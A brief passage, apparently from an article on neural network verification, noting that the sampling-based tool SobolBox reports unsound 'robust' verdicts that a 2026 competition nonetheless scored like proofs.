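Some sampling methods don't even give a probability. SobolBox, another tool in the 2026 competition, estimates the range of each output by sampling and optimisation, and reports "robust" if these ranges exclude a violation. The true ranges may be wider, and its developer calls the verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counted 204 of SobolBox's "robust" verdicts as solved tasks, on the same terms as proofs.
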